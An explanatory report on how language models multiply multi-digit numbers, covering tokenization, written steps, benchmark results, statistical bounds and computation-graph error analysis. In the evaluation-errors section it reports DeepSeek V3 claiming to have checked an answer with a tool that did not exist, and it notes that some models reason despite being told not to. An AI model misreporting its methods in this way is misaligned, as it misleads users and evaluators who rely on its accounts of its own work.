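# Multi-digit multiplication in language models: graph-based and code-emulation methods

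## What exact multiplication requires

Multi-digit multiplication, such as 29 × 43 = 1,247, is a common test of whether a language model can carry out a procedure without error. Language models are trained on a very large body of writing to continue text fluently, but fluency does not guarantee a correct product. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a hundred problems for each combination of digit lengths. It got 6 right when both numbers had four digits and none when both had five. The best models have since improved greatly. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on long sums and on products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, while Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, answered 23 of the 220 problems correctly.

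Exact multiplication requires every digit of the product to be correct. When a small model gets a product wrong, its answer is often about the right size. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that the wrong answers of one such model, Qwen3.5-2B, missed the true product by 1.1% on average. An answer of 1,237 for 29 × 43 is off by only 0.8%, but it is still useless to someone adding up an invoice.

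### How a language model produces a number

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters. Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), Llama 3 has a single token for 578, whereas Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 use three tokens, 5, 7 and 8. Longer numbers need several tokens under either scheme. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-style models group digits in threes from the left, so 1247 becomes 124 and 7, a split that isn't based on place value.

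Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token it knows. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process, called next-token prediction, produces everything the model writes. It is awkward for arithmetic because the answer normally appears from left to right. After "29 × 43 =", the model has to produce the 1 in 1247 first, but pencil-and-paper multiplication produces that digit last.

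Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. For example, it can bring together the 9 of 29 and the 3 of 43. A second component then processes the information at each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the list at the last position to predict the next token. Running through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

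A language model uses the same number of layers for every problem. Qwen3.5-0.8B applies the same 24 layers after "2 × 3 =" as after a product of two 20-digit numbers, which involves 400 single-digit multiplications. The model must do the work needed for each token in that token's pass through the layers, using any helpful results from earlier passes. Baeumel and colleagues found that this limit can matter even for addition. They trained small four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers. The best model that read and wrote numbers one digit at a time got every test problem right, while the best that read and wrote each number as a single token averaged 85%. Models that read separate digits but wrote the sum as a single token reached 99%, so the loss of accuracy from writing the whole sum at once also depended on how the operands were split into tokens.

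A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate text. If it writes 387 and 860 before it writes 1,247, later passes can read those two numbers through attention. Each extra token stores a result and adds another full pass through the layers. Researchers call such text a chain of thought or a scratchpad; this report uses the term "written steps". Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long series of these steps before they answer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a constant number of layers can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of elementary logic gates) of size T can solve. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that suitable transformers can follow ordinary textbook algorithms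 this way with only modest overhead. Both theorems show that suitable weights, the network's internal numbers, exist, but training may or may not find them.

The steps also have to be small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model trained to split a problem such as 983 × 43 into pieces such as 900 × 40, then add all the pieces on one line. The model got the single-digit products and the zeros right, but it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication because the format required it to add as many as nine numbers at once, with no subtotals.

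Multiplication without written steps is still possible. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that a transformer of fixed depth can multiply n-digit numbers directly if its width (the length of the list at each position) grows roughly with n² and it calculates with ordinary precision. With the coarse number formats that operators often use to save memory, the required size grows faster than any polynomial in n. So at ordinary precision, the obstacle is more in training a network to multiply this way than in what the network could represent.

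### Long multiplication in columns

The two numbers to multiply are the operands. Call the digits of the first a_0, a_1, a_2 and so on, counting from the right, and those of the second b_0, b_1, b_2. For 29 × 43 this gives a_0 = 9, a_1 = 2, b_0 = 3 and b_1 = 4. A digit in position i stands for that digit times 10^i, so the product a_i b_j belongs in column i + j of the answer. Adding up everything that belongs in column k gives the column sum:

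s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k

The column also receives a carry r_(k−1) from its right-hand neighbour; for the first column this is zero. The column sum and the incoming carry together make the running column total, s_k + r_(k−1). That total fixes two things, the output digit c_k and the carry r_k that goes on to the next column:

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10⌋

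"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten, which is the last digit of the total, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* to work out what a network has to keep track of. The formula applies to the running example as follows.

| Column k | Digit products | Column sum s_k | Carry in | Running total | Output digit | Carry out |
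|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 9 × 3 | 27 | 0 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 (tens) | 9 × 4 + 2 × 3 | 42 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 2 × 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (thousands) | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output digits give 1,247.

Most people learn to multiply by rows instead. To calculate 43 × 29, they multiply 43 by 9 to get 387, multiply 43 by 20 to get 860, and add the results to get 1,247. Both 387 and 860 are partial products, a term that also covers the product of two single digits. The row method uses the same four products of single digits as the column method (9 × 3, 9 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4) but adds them in a different order. A computation graph is a diagram with one node for each of these intermediate values and arrows showing which values are used to calculate which others.

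The number of digit products and the size of the carries both grow with the length of the operands. Two n-digit numbers have n² digit products, so the running example has 4 and a pair of four-digit numbers has 16. The carry in adding two numbers is never more than 1, but carries in multiplication can be much larger. Bolton and colleagues point out that in 99 × 99 the tens column totals 170 and carries 17. In 9,999 × 9,999, one column carries 35. A carry of that size changes the next two columns and can affect columns beyond them.

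The rule is the same in every column, however long the numbers are. A child who understands it on three-digit numbers can use it on thirty-digit ones, but a trained model will not necessarily do the same. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of one task, here multiplication problems with their answers or with full working. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model reproduces the examples, but the model may do so with a rule that works only for numbers of the lengths in those examples. Answering correctly on numbers longer than any in the training examples is called length generalisation, and it needs to be tested separately. A model also cannot store all the answers, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit ones.

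### Why the middle digits are the hard ones

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, use the example 592 × 392, which ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4. Rounding usually gives the first digit: 600 × 400 is 240,000, so the answer probably starts with 2, and it does (232,064). Similarly, for 29 × 43, rounding to 30 × 40 = 1,200 gives the leading 1 and, by luck, the 2 as well, while 9 × 3 = 27 gives the final 7. The tens digit has no such shortcut. It depends on 9 × 4, 2 × 3 and the carry from 9 × 3, and if that carry is off by one, the digit is wrong.

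Longer operands require combining more digit products. With two four-digit numbers, the columns from right to left contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 digit products, and the eighth column holds only a carry. The middle columns, which contain the most products, also receive large carries.

Bai and colleagues note that digit c_k depends on every pair of operand digits with i + j ≤ k, so the leading digit depends on all of them. The low columns can affect the leading digit only through a chain of carries, and the carry that reaches it is usually too small to change it. Sometimes it does change, though. 316 × 316 is 99,856 and 317 × 317 is 100,489, so adding one to the last digit of each operand changes the leading digit from 9 to 1. Gambardella and colleagues give a 20-digit example of the same effect. An estimate of the first digit is therefore likely to be right, but not guaranteed.

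Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, quantified the point about the middle for binary numbers by counting how many single-bit changes to the operands would flip a given bit of the product. The count was especially high for the middle bits, where their trained models also did worst. Someone who checks only the two ends of a model's output can therefore miss an error, because a wrong product can have the right length, opening digits and final digit.

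### Where the arithmetic happens

A correct product on a screen does not reveal what computed it. There are three possibilities.

The model can leave the arithmetic to outside software. It writes a calculator request or a short program containing 29 and 43, and the software runs it and puts 1,247 back into the text. An interpreter, the software that executes program code, multiplies exactly, but the model can still make a mistake when copying the operands into the request or the result out of it. Users may not realise how often commercial assistants work this way. Bolton and colleagues write that production models often use tools for larger calculations, and Bai and colleagues caution that some proprietary models that multiply correctly may be relying on them.

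A model may multiply in written steps, with the network computing each small result and the text storing it. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models on nine numerical tasks and found that they depended heavily on long written reasoning. Testers estimate the accuracy of this approach from a sample of problems, and a wrong answer may look the same as a right one. In Mohsenvand's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors, all on very long sums, and each was a complete answer in the same form as the correct ones.

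A model may also multiply inside the network, with no written working between the question and the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a model as doing intermediate steps of this kind "in its head". The model makes one pass for each token of the answer, and later passes can read the digits already written. But each pass has to work out its own digit products and carries within the fixed stack of layers, and an observer sees none of them.

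When a transcript shows a Python program followed by 1247, an interpreter may have run the program, or the model may have predicted what the program would print, which is code emulation. In code emulation, the network does the arithmetic and can get it wrong. Some systems split the work between the network and a runtime, the conventional code around the model. In Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, the runtime lays out the digits and chooses which three cells of the page the network sees next, and the network supplies every digit of the result.

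What a method's accuracy figure measures depends on which of these it uses. A perfect score with a calculator attached is evidence that the model copies numbers reliably and calls the calculator when it should. It isn't evidence that the same model could compute the 4 in 1,247 without one.

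## How to measure whether a model multiplies correctly

A model's accuracy on multiplication depends on how long the operands are and on what the model is allowed to do before it answers. A score of "95% on multiplication" could describe two-digit problems solved with a calculator or 20-digit problems solved without one. A useful test fixes these conditions in advance and reports them with the score.

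### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses the number of digits in each operand. Both lengths matter because multiplying a 20-digit number by a one-digit number takes far less work than multiplying it by another 20-digit number. A good test covers several lengths, with a separate score for each, because accuracy often stays near 100% up to some length and then falls steeply.

For each length, a short program draws the operands at random, with a first digit from 1 to 9 and the other digits from 0 to 9. Hand-picked problems are a poor substitute because a small change to the operands can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when the software always takes the model's most probable token (*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). Random operands miss some cases that matter in practice, such as round prices or long runs of nines. Testers can add these as a separate set with its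 own score.

The tester then states whether the model may write out steps, whether it may call tools, and how many solved examples the prompt contains. Many current models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering, which can greatly change the result. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3 at minimal and high settings to isolate the effect of extended reasoning. The test also needs a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a reply may use, including any reasoning hidden from the user.

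The score should be exact-match accuracy, the share of problems in which every digit is right. A rule fixed beforehand extracts the answer from each reply, and software that handles whole numbers of any size compares it with the true product. Wrong answers should be counted separately from replies cut off at the length limit. A user can see that a cut-off reply has no answer, and raising the limit may fix it. A wrong product in a finished reply gives the user no visible sign of the error, and raising the limit would not fix it.

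### The October 2026 comparison

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad paper has the most complete recent test of this kind. The test has 220 problems, 20 at each of eleven lengths. The 120 products use operands of 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 20 digits, and the 100 sums use numbers of 10 to 1,000 digits. Mohsenvand pre-registered the comparison and its scoring rule, fixing both on record before running any model. He prompted each model for the exact integer in a marked box and counted the last boxed integer as the answer. A reply that gave no answer or ran out of tokens counted as wrong.

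The test covered ten language models. Each had one attempt per problem, with no tools and a limit of 32,768 output tokens, including reasoning. Nine models reasoned before answering, eight of them at a high setting or the highest available. The tenth, the small Qwen3.5-0.8B, ran both with and without its reasoning mode, and its limit without reasoning was only 4,096 tokens. The table gives the number of correct answers and, in brackets, the number of replies that reached the token limit, if any.

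| Model | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits | All products (of 120) | All sums (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 96 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 87 (9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 79 (17) |
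| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 (13) | 107 (13) | 61 (35) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 (4) | 3 (17) | 99 (21) | 50 (47) |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 (3) | 2 (18) | 98 (21) | 54 (42) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 (1) | 9 | 5 | 93 (1) | 63 (17) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 20 | 15 (4) | 14 (6) | 6 (11) | 7 (13) | 82 (34) | 39 (59) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no reasoning | 15 (4) | 8 (9) | 0 (14) | 0 (20) | 0 (19) | 0 (20) | 23 (86) | 0 (88) |
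| Qwen3.5-0.8B, reasoning | 3 (17) | 0 (20) | 0 (20) | 0 (20) | 0 (20) | 0 (20) | 3 (117) | 0 (100) |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 produced their wrong sums well within the budget, and these differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. Gemini exhausted its budget in nine of its 13 errors.

Among the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also got all 120 products right. Mistral-Large-4, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3 got every product right up to 10 digits, but each got only 2 to 7 out of 20 right at 20 digits. These three models failed 56 products in total, 55 of them because the reply ran out of tokens. Every 20-digit product they finished was right.

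Gemma 4 31B missed 27 products, and for 26 of those it gave a complete but wrong answer. Its total was only six away from gpt-oss-120b's, but its kind of failure was worse than that model's for someone who needs correct products.

Long multiplication needs far fewer than 32,768 tokens. For two 20-digit numbers, the 20 rows and their running subtotals come to about 1,200 digits, so the models that ran out of tokens were writing far more than the method requires. A larger budget might have let them finish some of these products, but we can't tell from the test how many would have been right.

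The two rows for Qwen3.5-0.8B show that reasoning can also hurt. With reasoning on, the model used up its whole budget on 17 of the 20 products of two-digit numbers. With reasoning off, it still wrote a lot of text, so that row doesn't measure immediate answers. Four of its replies to the two-digit problems ran past 4,096 tokens, although the answers have at most four digits.

Mohsenvand ran this comparison to evaluate his own system, Sketchpad, which got all 220 problems right. He fixed the problems and the scoring in advance, which limits how much his stake in Sketchpad could have affected the result. The choice of budget still matters, because a different budget would have changed several open-weight models' scores.

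Accuracy figures from 2023 still circulate, but they are not evidence about the models of late 2026, nine of which got all 20 four-digit products right in Mohsenvand's test. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of products right when both numbers had three digits, 4% with four digits and 0% with five. ChatGPT got 55% right at three digits. Qiu and colleagues found closely matching results in smaller samples from GPT-4.

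### Answers given at once

Those nine models could all write out their reasoning before answering. When models can't do that, their results are much worse and vary far more from model to model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the same 1,000 random multiplication problems, each with two four-digit numbers, and required an immediate answer. They mainly studied whether meaningless filler text before the answer improves accuracy, but they also measured each model without filler.

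The researchers switched off each model's reasoning mode and instructed the model to reply with only the number. Before the test problem, the prompt showed ten solved problems without working. Where a provider's interface allowed it, the researchers also began the reply with "Answer:", so that the model had to continue with the product.

| Model | Correct at once, four-digit products |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
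| GPT-5.5* | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.2* | 33.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% |

*The researchers could not begin the reply for these models.

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, scored 99.3% through an online service and 90.6% on the same problems when the researchers ran it themselves. On their own machines, it scored 0.0% when they left out the ten solved examples. The model did not learn to multiply from ten examples, so the zero probably has more to do with the form of its replies than with its arithmetic.

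Some models also reason when told not to. The researchers discarded those replies, but this can inflate the score because the remaining problems may be easier. They measured the effect on another task, strings of five to seven nested operations with filler text before the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned anyway in 61% of its replies and scored 67% on the rest. When the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves, it almost never reasoned, and its score fell to 57 or 58%. They could not do this for the three models marked with an asterisk, so those scores may be too high.

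Accuracy falls at much shorter lengths when models answer without written steps. Baherwani and colleagues report that most models get over 90% of three-digit products right this way, but that frontier models cannot do five-digit products. With written steps, eight of Mohsenvand's ten models got all 20 six-digit products right.

The five-digit limit dates from July 2026 and may already be out of date. The LessWrong forum post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which models track several variables through a long list of small calculations and write only the final value. Before its success rate fell to half, GPT-6 Astra could follow lists about four times as long as those the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could follow. On versions meant to rule out shortcuts, Astra's lists were still about three times as long. The models used no reasoning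 tokens, but the post gives no scores for multi-digit multiplication, so it doesn't show how large the numbers can be for Astra to multiply them without reasoning tokens.

### What a sample can establish

A model that sometimes makes mistakes can still get a perfect score on a sample. If it gets a fraction p of all problems of some length right, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen ones all right is p^n. For example, a model that gets 97% of problems right has a 54% chance of a perfect score on a 20-problem test.

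To find out what a perfect score rules out, one can look for the value of p at which such a score would happen only 5% of the time:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a model answers 20 out of 20 problems correctly, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its accuracy is about 86%. For 120 out of 120, it is about 97.5%. As a rule of thumb, a model that answers all n problems correctly could still have an error rate as high as 3/n.

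| Correct answers, with no errors | True accuracy is at least (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 59 | 95.0% |
| 120 | 97.5% |
| 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The four models that got all of Mohsenvand's products right therefore have a lower bound on accuracy of about 97.5% for the mix of lengths in that test. For 20-digit products alone, the bound is 86%, because the test included only 20 of them. The models may well be much more accurate than this, but the sample is too small to show it. An accuracy of 97.5% would mean 25 wrong products in every thousand, which is far too many for invoices.

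Small samples give equally imprecise estimates for models that make errors. Mistral-Large-4 solved 7 of 20 problems at 20 digits, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 59% (a two-sided 95% interval). Mohsenvand notes that a gap of a few problems between two models is within sampling variation, so the scores of 217 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 216 for Claude Opus 5.5 do not show that either is better.

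These bounds assume that the problems are independent random draws from the kind of problem the user cares about. Asking the same question five times doesn't count as five problems. A bound for random 20-digit operands doesn't apply to 30-digit operands, or to operands chosen to cause long chains of carries.

### Common errors of evaluation

Digit accuracy, the share of individual digits that are right, overstates how well a poor model multiplies. For 29 × 43, which is 1,247, the wrong answer 1,237 has a digit accuracy of 75%. Dziri and colleagues found that models learn the easy patterns in the first and last digits of a product. Suppose a model always gets the first two and last two digits of an eight-digit product right and guesses the middle four at random. Its digit accuracy will average 55%, but it will get only one product in ten thousand right.

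An average over many lengths can also mislead if most of the operands are short. In Mohsenvand's test, gpt-oss-120b got 82.5% of all products right but only 15% of those with 20-digit operands. If the test had stopped at 10 digits, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-6.1 Sol would both have had perfect scores. For someone multiplying 15-digit numbers, a score at that length is more informative than an average.

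A hidden tool can also produce the answers, so that the test measures the tool instead of the model. It is safer to call the model through its API with every tool switched off, and to keep the full record of each reply. A model's account of its own methods is not reliable evidence. In one reply in *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of 67 models, DeepSeek V3 referred to a check with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.

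The same test also uses only seven fixed multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and asks each one five times. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35, but those scores cover only seven different problems. Numbers with such regular digits are also popular examples, so the training data may include their products.

The second problem was that the answer key had the wrong product for the nine-digit question, which no model was recorded as solving in May 2025. The script computed the product in JavaScript, whose ordinary numbers can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10^15. The true product has 18 digits, so JavaScript rounded it, and the script would have marked a correct reply wrong. The update fixed the key but didn't rerun the older models, so their recorded failures on that question are unreliable.

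Dropping unfinished replies from the score can also inflate it. At 20 digits, gpt-oss-120b would then score 100%, based on three answers. The share of finished answers that are right is useful only alongside the share of problems the model finished.

Some studies compare a program with a language model that has to answer without tools. A conventional program that multiplies digit by digit is exact for any numbers that fit in the computer's memory, so it will beat the model, but this doesn't show whether the program improves the model. Tuncer and colleagues' comparison of a graph-based algorithm with GPT-4, discussed below, raises this problem. To find out whether a method helps, a tester has to run the same model on the same problems with and without the method, and record whether the network or the software computed the digits. If the method gives the model an interpreter, the model should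 also have one when tested without the method.

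## Multiplication as a graph of single-digit steps

Dziri and colleagues drew long multiplication as a computation graph and compared language models' written working with it, value by value, to find where a calculation went wrong, which the wrong product alone does not show. They also argued from the graph that accuracy must collapse as the operands get longer. The comparison is still useful for diagnosing errors, but the argument depends on assumptions that not all later models satisfy.

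### The graph for 29 × 43

A computation graph is built from a fixed procedure and a list of basic operations. For long multiplication, Dziri and colleagues used five: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit of a number, taking its carry, and joining digits into a longer number. The graph's nodes are the values in the calculation, and every complete path along its arrows starts at an operand digit and ends at the finished product.

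In the running example, 43 is multiplied by each digit of 29 in turn:

| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | the operand digits 4, 3, 2 and 9 |
| 1 | 3 × 9 = 27, 4 × 9 = 36, 3 × 2 = 6, 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 2 | last digit 7 and carry 2 (from 27), last digit 6 and carry 0 (from 6) |
| 3 | 36 + 2 = 38, 8 + 0 = 8 |
| 4 | 38 and 7 joined to make 387, 8 and 6 joined to make 86 |
| 5 | 387 + 860 = 1,247 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an operand digit. The graph's depth is its highest layer, which is 5 here. The average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, 17 / 5 = 3.4.

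The width should reflect how many values the calculation has to keep available at once. Dziri and colleagues define it as the most common shortest distance from an operand digit to a node. In this graph, that distance is 2, and six nodes share it. Read literally, the definition gives a width of 2, although six is closer to the number of values the width should reflect.

The arrows never form a loop, so a model can write the values in an order where each one follows everything it depends on.

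Multiplying two n-digit numbers requires n² single-digit products and about as many additions, since nearly every product has to be added to something. If multiplying two digits and adding the carry counts as one step, and adding the resulting digit to a running total counts as another, the calculation takes about 2n² steps, or 32 for four-digit numbers and 800 for 20-digit ones. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, which works in steps of roughly this size, takes 56 steps to multiply a five-digit number by a four-digit one and 96 to multiply two six-digit numbers. Both counts fit the formula n(2m + 4) for an m-digit number times an n-digit one, which gives 880 steps for two 20-digit numbers.

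The rows 387 and 860 do not depend on each other, so a longer multiplier makes the graph wider by adding rows. Replacing 43 with a longer number makes the graph deeper, because the chain of carries within each row gets longer.

### The 2023 experiments

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3, FlanT5 and LLaMA between January and May 2023. Besides multiplication, they also gave the models a logic puzzle and a problem of choosing numbers from a list, with 500 test examples for each task.

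The first experiments used prompting alone, and accuracy on multiplication fell as the average parallelism of the graph rose. Adding solved problems to the prompt without their working barely helped. Including the full working raised GPT-4's accuracy at most problem sizes, but accuracy still dropped to zero on the largest.

Next they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers. The questions covered almost every problem up to 4-by-2 or 3-by-3 digits, except for 10% set aside for validation and 10% for testing. The model was nearly perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

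Fine-tuning GPT-3 on written steps gave the same pattern. Trained on problems up to three digits by two, the model was almost perfect at those sizes but failed on wider or deeper graphs. The researchers also continued training far past the point where accuracy levelled off, because some networks suddenly begin to generalise late in training, an effect called grokking. They spent $50,000 on 60 passes through the questions and answers and $40,000 on 40 passes through the written steps, but the model did not improve on larger problems.

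To test whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens caused its errors, the researchers trained GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, from scratch with one token per digit. They used 90 million examples of up to four digits by four, but the model still failed on test problems with three-digit operands. Covering every problem up to five digits by five would have taken 9.1 billion examples. The researchers estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 on that many examples would cost about $12 million without written steps and $700 million with written steps.

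They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen before. They traced each value in a test problem back to the operand digits and checked whether the same piece of calculation occurred in the training data. Matches were much more common in problems the model got right. This is a correlation, and the drop in accuracy outside the trained sizes is more direct evidence that the models had not learned a general rule.

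The format of the written steps may explain part of that drop. In the researchers' worked example for 35 × 90, the model builds each row digit by digit but then adds the rows in a single line. A longer multiplier puts more rows into that line, so the larger test problems contained steps bigger than any in training. The six-layer model in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* failed at the same kind of line.

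### Local, inherited and hidden errors

Dziri and colleagues classified each value in a model's working by comparing it with the correct graph and with the inputs the model had written for it. If a model working on 29 × 43 writes 3 × 9 = 24, it has made a local error, because the inputs are right but the result is wrong. If it then takes 4 as the last digit of 24, it has made a propagation error, because it has done the right operation on a wrong input. If it later writes 384 and 860 but gives their sum as 1,247, it has made a restoration error, because 1,247 is the right answer to the problem but 384 + 860 is 1,244. A value counts as fully correct only if it and every value it depends on are right and correctly computed.

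The categories do not cover every case. Both 24 and 27 carry 2, so the model in this example would still get 36 + 2 = 38. The node for 38 and both its inputs have the right values, so it fits none of the three error types, but it is not fully correct either, because the 24 earlier in the graph is wrong.

Dziri and colleagues applied the sorting to GPT-4, prompted with worked examples, and to GPT-3 fine-tuned on written steps. Almost every value in the graph's first layers was fully correct, but the share of fully correct values fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the models could do single steps but could not plan and combine them. But a person who understood the method perfectly and occasionally slipped would produce the same pattern, because one early slip spoils every value that depends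 on it. So the counts, which show where the errors began, don't establish whether the model understood the procedure.

Restoration errors are harder to explain as slips. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size the fine-tuned model had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised frequent products from their original training data. The network may also have computed some answers directly, without relying on the steps it wrote.

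### Which digits a model can guess

To measure how far a few input digits give away each digit of a product, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output digit Y that disappears once one knows some input digits X:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when X is known. A value of 1 means that X fully determines the digit, and 0 means that X gives no information about it.

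For the last digit of the product, the last digits of both operands together score 1, while either alone scores 0.22. The two leading digits score 0.79 for the first digit of the product but at most 0.10 for the second. For two five-digit operands, no single input digit or pair of digits scores above 0.01 for any of the six middle digits of the product. The models' partly correct answers matched these predictions, with and without written steps.

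Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found the same pattern when they fine-tuned two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer directly. Accuracy was close to 100% at the first and last digits but fell below 10% in the middle, no better than guessing. They also tested whether the models used partial products. Training on two-digit multiplication improved the models' accuracy on the partial products of three common methods by 10 to 18 percentage points. But training on partial products first made them worse at multiplication. Learning the values at the graph's nodes evidently did not teach these models how to combine them.

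### How errors compound

Suppose a calculation has m steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors at different steps are independent and the model never corrects one, it gets the whole calculation right with probability p^m. In the table, m = 2n² for two n-digit operands.

| Digits per operand | Steps | Success at p = 0.99 | Success at p = 0.999 | Success at p = 0.9999 | p needed for 95% success |
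|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 72% | 97% | 99.7% | 0.9984 |
| 10 | 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% | 0.9997 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.03% | 45% | 92% | 0.99994 |
| 50 | 5,000 | about 0% | 0.7% | 61% | 0.99999 |

A model that makes an error once in a thousand steps gets fewer than half of 20-digit products right, although almost every line of its working is correct.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the longest task a model can complete with success rate s:

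H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error when p = 0.999, and 6,931 steps when p = 0.9999. The number of steps in multiplication grows with the square of the operand length, so making a tenth as many errors roughly triples the length a model can handle at that success rate, from about 19 digits to about 59.

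### The formal results

Dziri and colleagues proved two versions of the compounding argument. One concerns width. It treats a product as n separate rows, each wrong with probability ε, and assumes that the model adds the rows without error. Two different sets of rows can occasionally have the same total, which would hide a mistake, and c_n is an upper bound on the chance of that. Then

P(wrong product) > 1 − c_n − (1 − ε)^n (1 − c_n)

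In long multiplication c_n shrinks towards zero as the number of rows grows, so the probability of a wrong product approaches 1.

The result on depth concerns a chain in which each step uses the result of the one before. A single row is such a chain: the model multiplies the next digit, adds the carry, writes a digit and passes on a new carry. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is right, and let c be the highest chance that it gives the right result when its input is wrong. If s_n is the probability of being right after n steps, then

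s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) s_(n−1) + c

As n grows, this upper limit on success approaches c / (c + ε). The paper's main text says in both cases that the probability of failure "decreases" exponentially, but the formulas and proofs show that it rises.

Both results apply to any solver with a fixed error rate, including a person working by hand. They describe what happens as n grows without limit, so finding the length at which a particular model starts to fail requires measuring its ε.

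The result on depth also depends heavily on c. Dziri and colleagues take c to be much smaller than ε because they count only lucky recoveries, where a wrong input happens to lead to the right output. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, the long-run success rate is at most about 9%. But a model that rereads its working and corrects it has a much larger c. A 1% chance of correcting an error at each later step raises the bound to 91%, and a 10% chance raises it to 99%. The theorem still holds for such a model, but it no longer implies that the model will usually fail.

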